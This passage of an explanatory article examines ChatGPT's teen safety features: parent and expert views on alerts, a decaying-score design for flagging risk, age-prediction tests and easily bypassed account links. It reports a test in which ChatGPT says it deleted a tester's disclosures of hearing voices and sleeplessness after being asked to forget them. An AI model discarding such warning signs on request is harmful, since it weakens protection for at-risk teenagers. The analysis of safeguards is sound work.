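The two groups also differed on what should happen next. The experts would notify an adult only in a crisis and otherwise rely on safeguards aimed at the young person and on better links to professional help. Parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well. They also wanted some context, a summary of the risky exchange and advice on how to bring it up.

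The difference between parents and experts may partly reflect what each group would lose by being wrong. A parent has one child and would gladly sit through ten awkward conversations to avoid missing a real danger. A psychologist who has seen many teenagers say dark things and recover is more likely to think about the ten conversations that weren't needed. The sample was small, with eight parents and 13 experts in the main study. Yu and colleagues accepted a relevant degree as expertise, and they counted people who were both parents and experts as experts. The study shows that the two groups judged the same conversations differently, but not whose judgment would find more teenagers in danger.

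Each approach would miss some teenagers. A detector that waits for a pattern will respond too late to a teenager who has never mentioned suicide before but has a plan for tonight. The Youth AI Safety Institute believes it found this failure in ChatGPT. A detector that assesses each message separately will miss a teenager who never writes anything explicit but sounds a little more hopeless each week.

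A system can combine the two. Suppose each message gets points for how worrying it is, the total halves every week, and the system alerts a reviewer when the total reaches ten. A suicide plan for tonight gets ten points, which alerts the reviewer immediately. A joke about dying of boredom in physics gets none. A remark such as "nobody would notice if I was gone" gets three. A teenager who writes something like it twice a week has six points after the first week, nine after the second and 10.5 after the third, so a reviewer reads the conversation in the third week. If the teenager made those two remarks in only one bad week, the total would shrink from six without triggering an alert.

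This kind of system has to keep a record of a teenager's lowest moments for weeks, which is uncomfortable for anyone who values private conversations. It also needs a rule for what happens when the teenager takes something back. In one of the institute's tests, a tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then wrote that it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult. A teenager should be able to delete most things, but a sudden request to forget symptoms like these could be a reason for concern. The company could keep a short-lived safety record, provided it told teenagers so beforehand.

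The parents in this study would probably want to hear about all three of the 15-year-old's conversations, since their list included sex and drugs, and alcohol is closely related. The experts would probably report only the self-harm, and perhaps not the first mention of it.

### Teenagers whom no alert can reach

All of this assumes OpenAI knows the user is a teenager. A 15-year-old who enters an adult's year of birth gets an adult account. OpenAI says it automatically moves users into ChatGPT for Teens if its system estimates that they are under 18. The system considers factors such as the subjects they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age they give.

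The institute tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, about locker combinations, summer camps, middle school homework and needing a lift from their parents. They said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. A parent who saw ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old could easily assume that the protections were on.

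OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. That is a long time for a teenager in a crisis, although OpenAI adds some content protections in the meantime, weaker than those for known teenagers. The institute's test ran for one week, so it shows that the switch isn't quick, but not that it never happens.

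The company has a reason to be careful, because in age prediction, as in danger alerts, even a small error rate affects many people when there are many users. If it wrongly classed 1% of 500 million adults as teenagers, five million people would lose features until they proved their age. An adult might be misclassified for writing "I'm 13" in a story, or a teacher for pasting in a pupil's essay. Requiring everyone to show identification would be more accurate, but adults would lose privacy, and some teenagers would still borrow a parent's account.

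Even if ChatGPT correctly predicts that a user is a teenager, it can't alert a parent unless the account is linked. Testers from the Family Online Safety Institute concluded in November 2025 that ChatGPT's account protections were optional and easy to bypass, according to *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, an article from the security company Malwarebytes. A teenager with a linked account can open a second account, use ChatGPT without logging in, or ask a different chatbot.

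An alert therefore depends on several steps, and detection is only the last. Suppose 1,000 teenagers tell ChatGPT that they are in serious danger. If 80% of them have accounts that OpenAI treats as teenage accounts, a quarter of those accounts are linked to a parent, and the alerts catch 60% of the cases on linked accounts, then 120 parents get an alert. Improving the detector to catch 90% of cases would raise that number to 180, while linking half of the teenage accounts, with the same detector, would raise it to 240.

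The real numbers are unknown, and the families easiest to persuade are probably those in which the teenager would have told a parent anyway. Teenagers can also refuse a link or end it, so OpenAI can't raise the number of linked accounts just by asking parents. It has to offer terms that a 15-year-old will accept. If frequent false alarms embarrassed teenagers, some would unlink their accounts, and the system would then miss real dangers that its software could have recognised.
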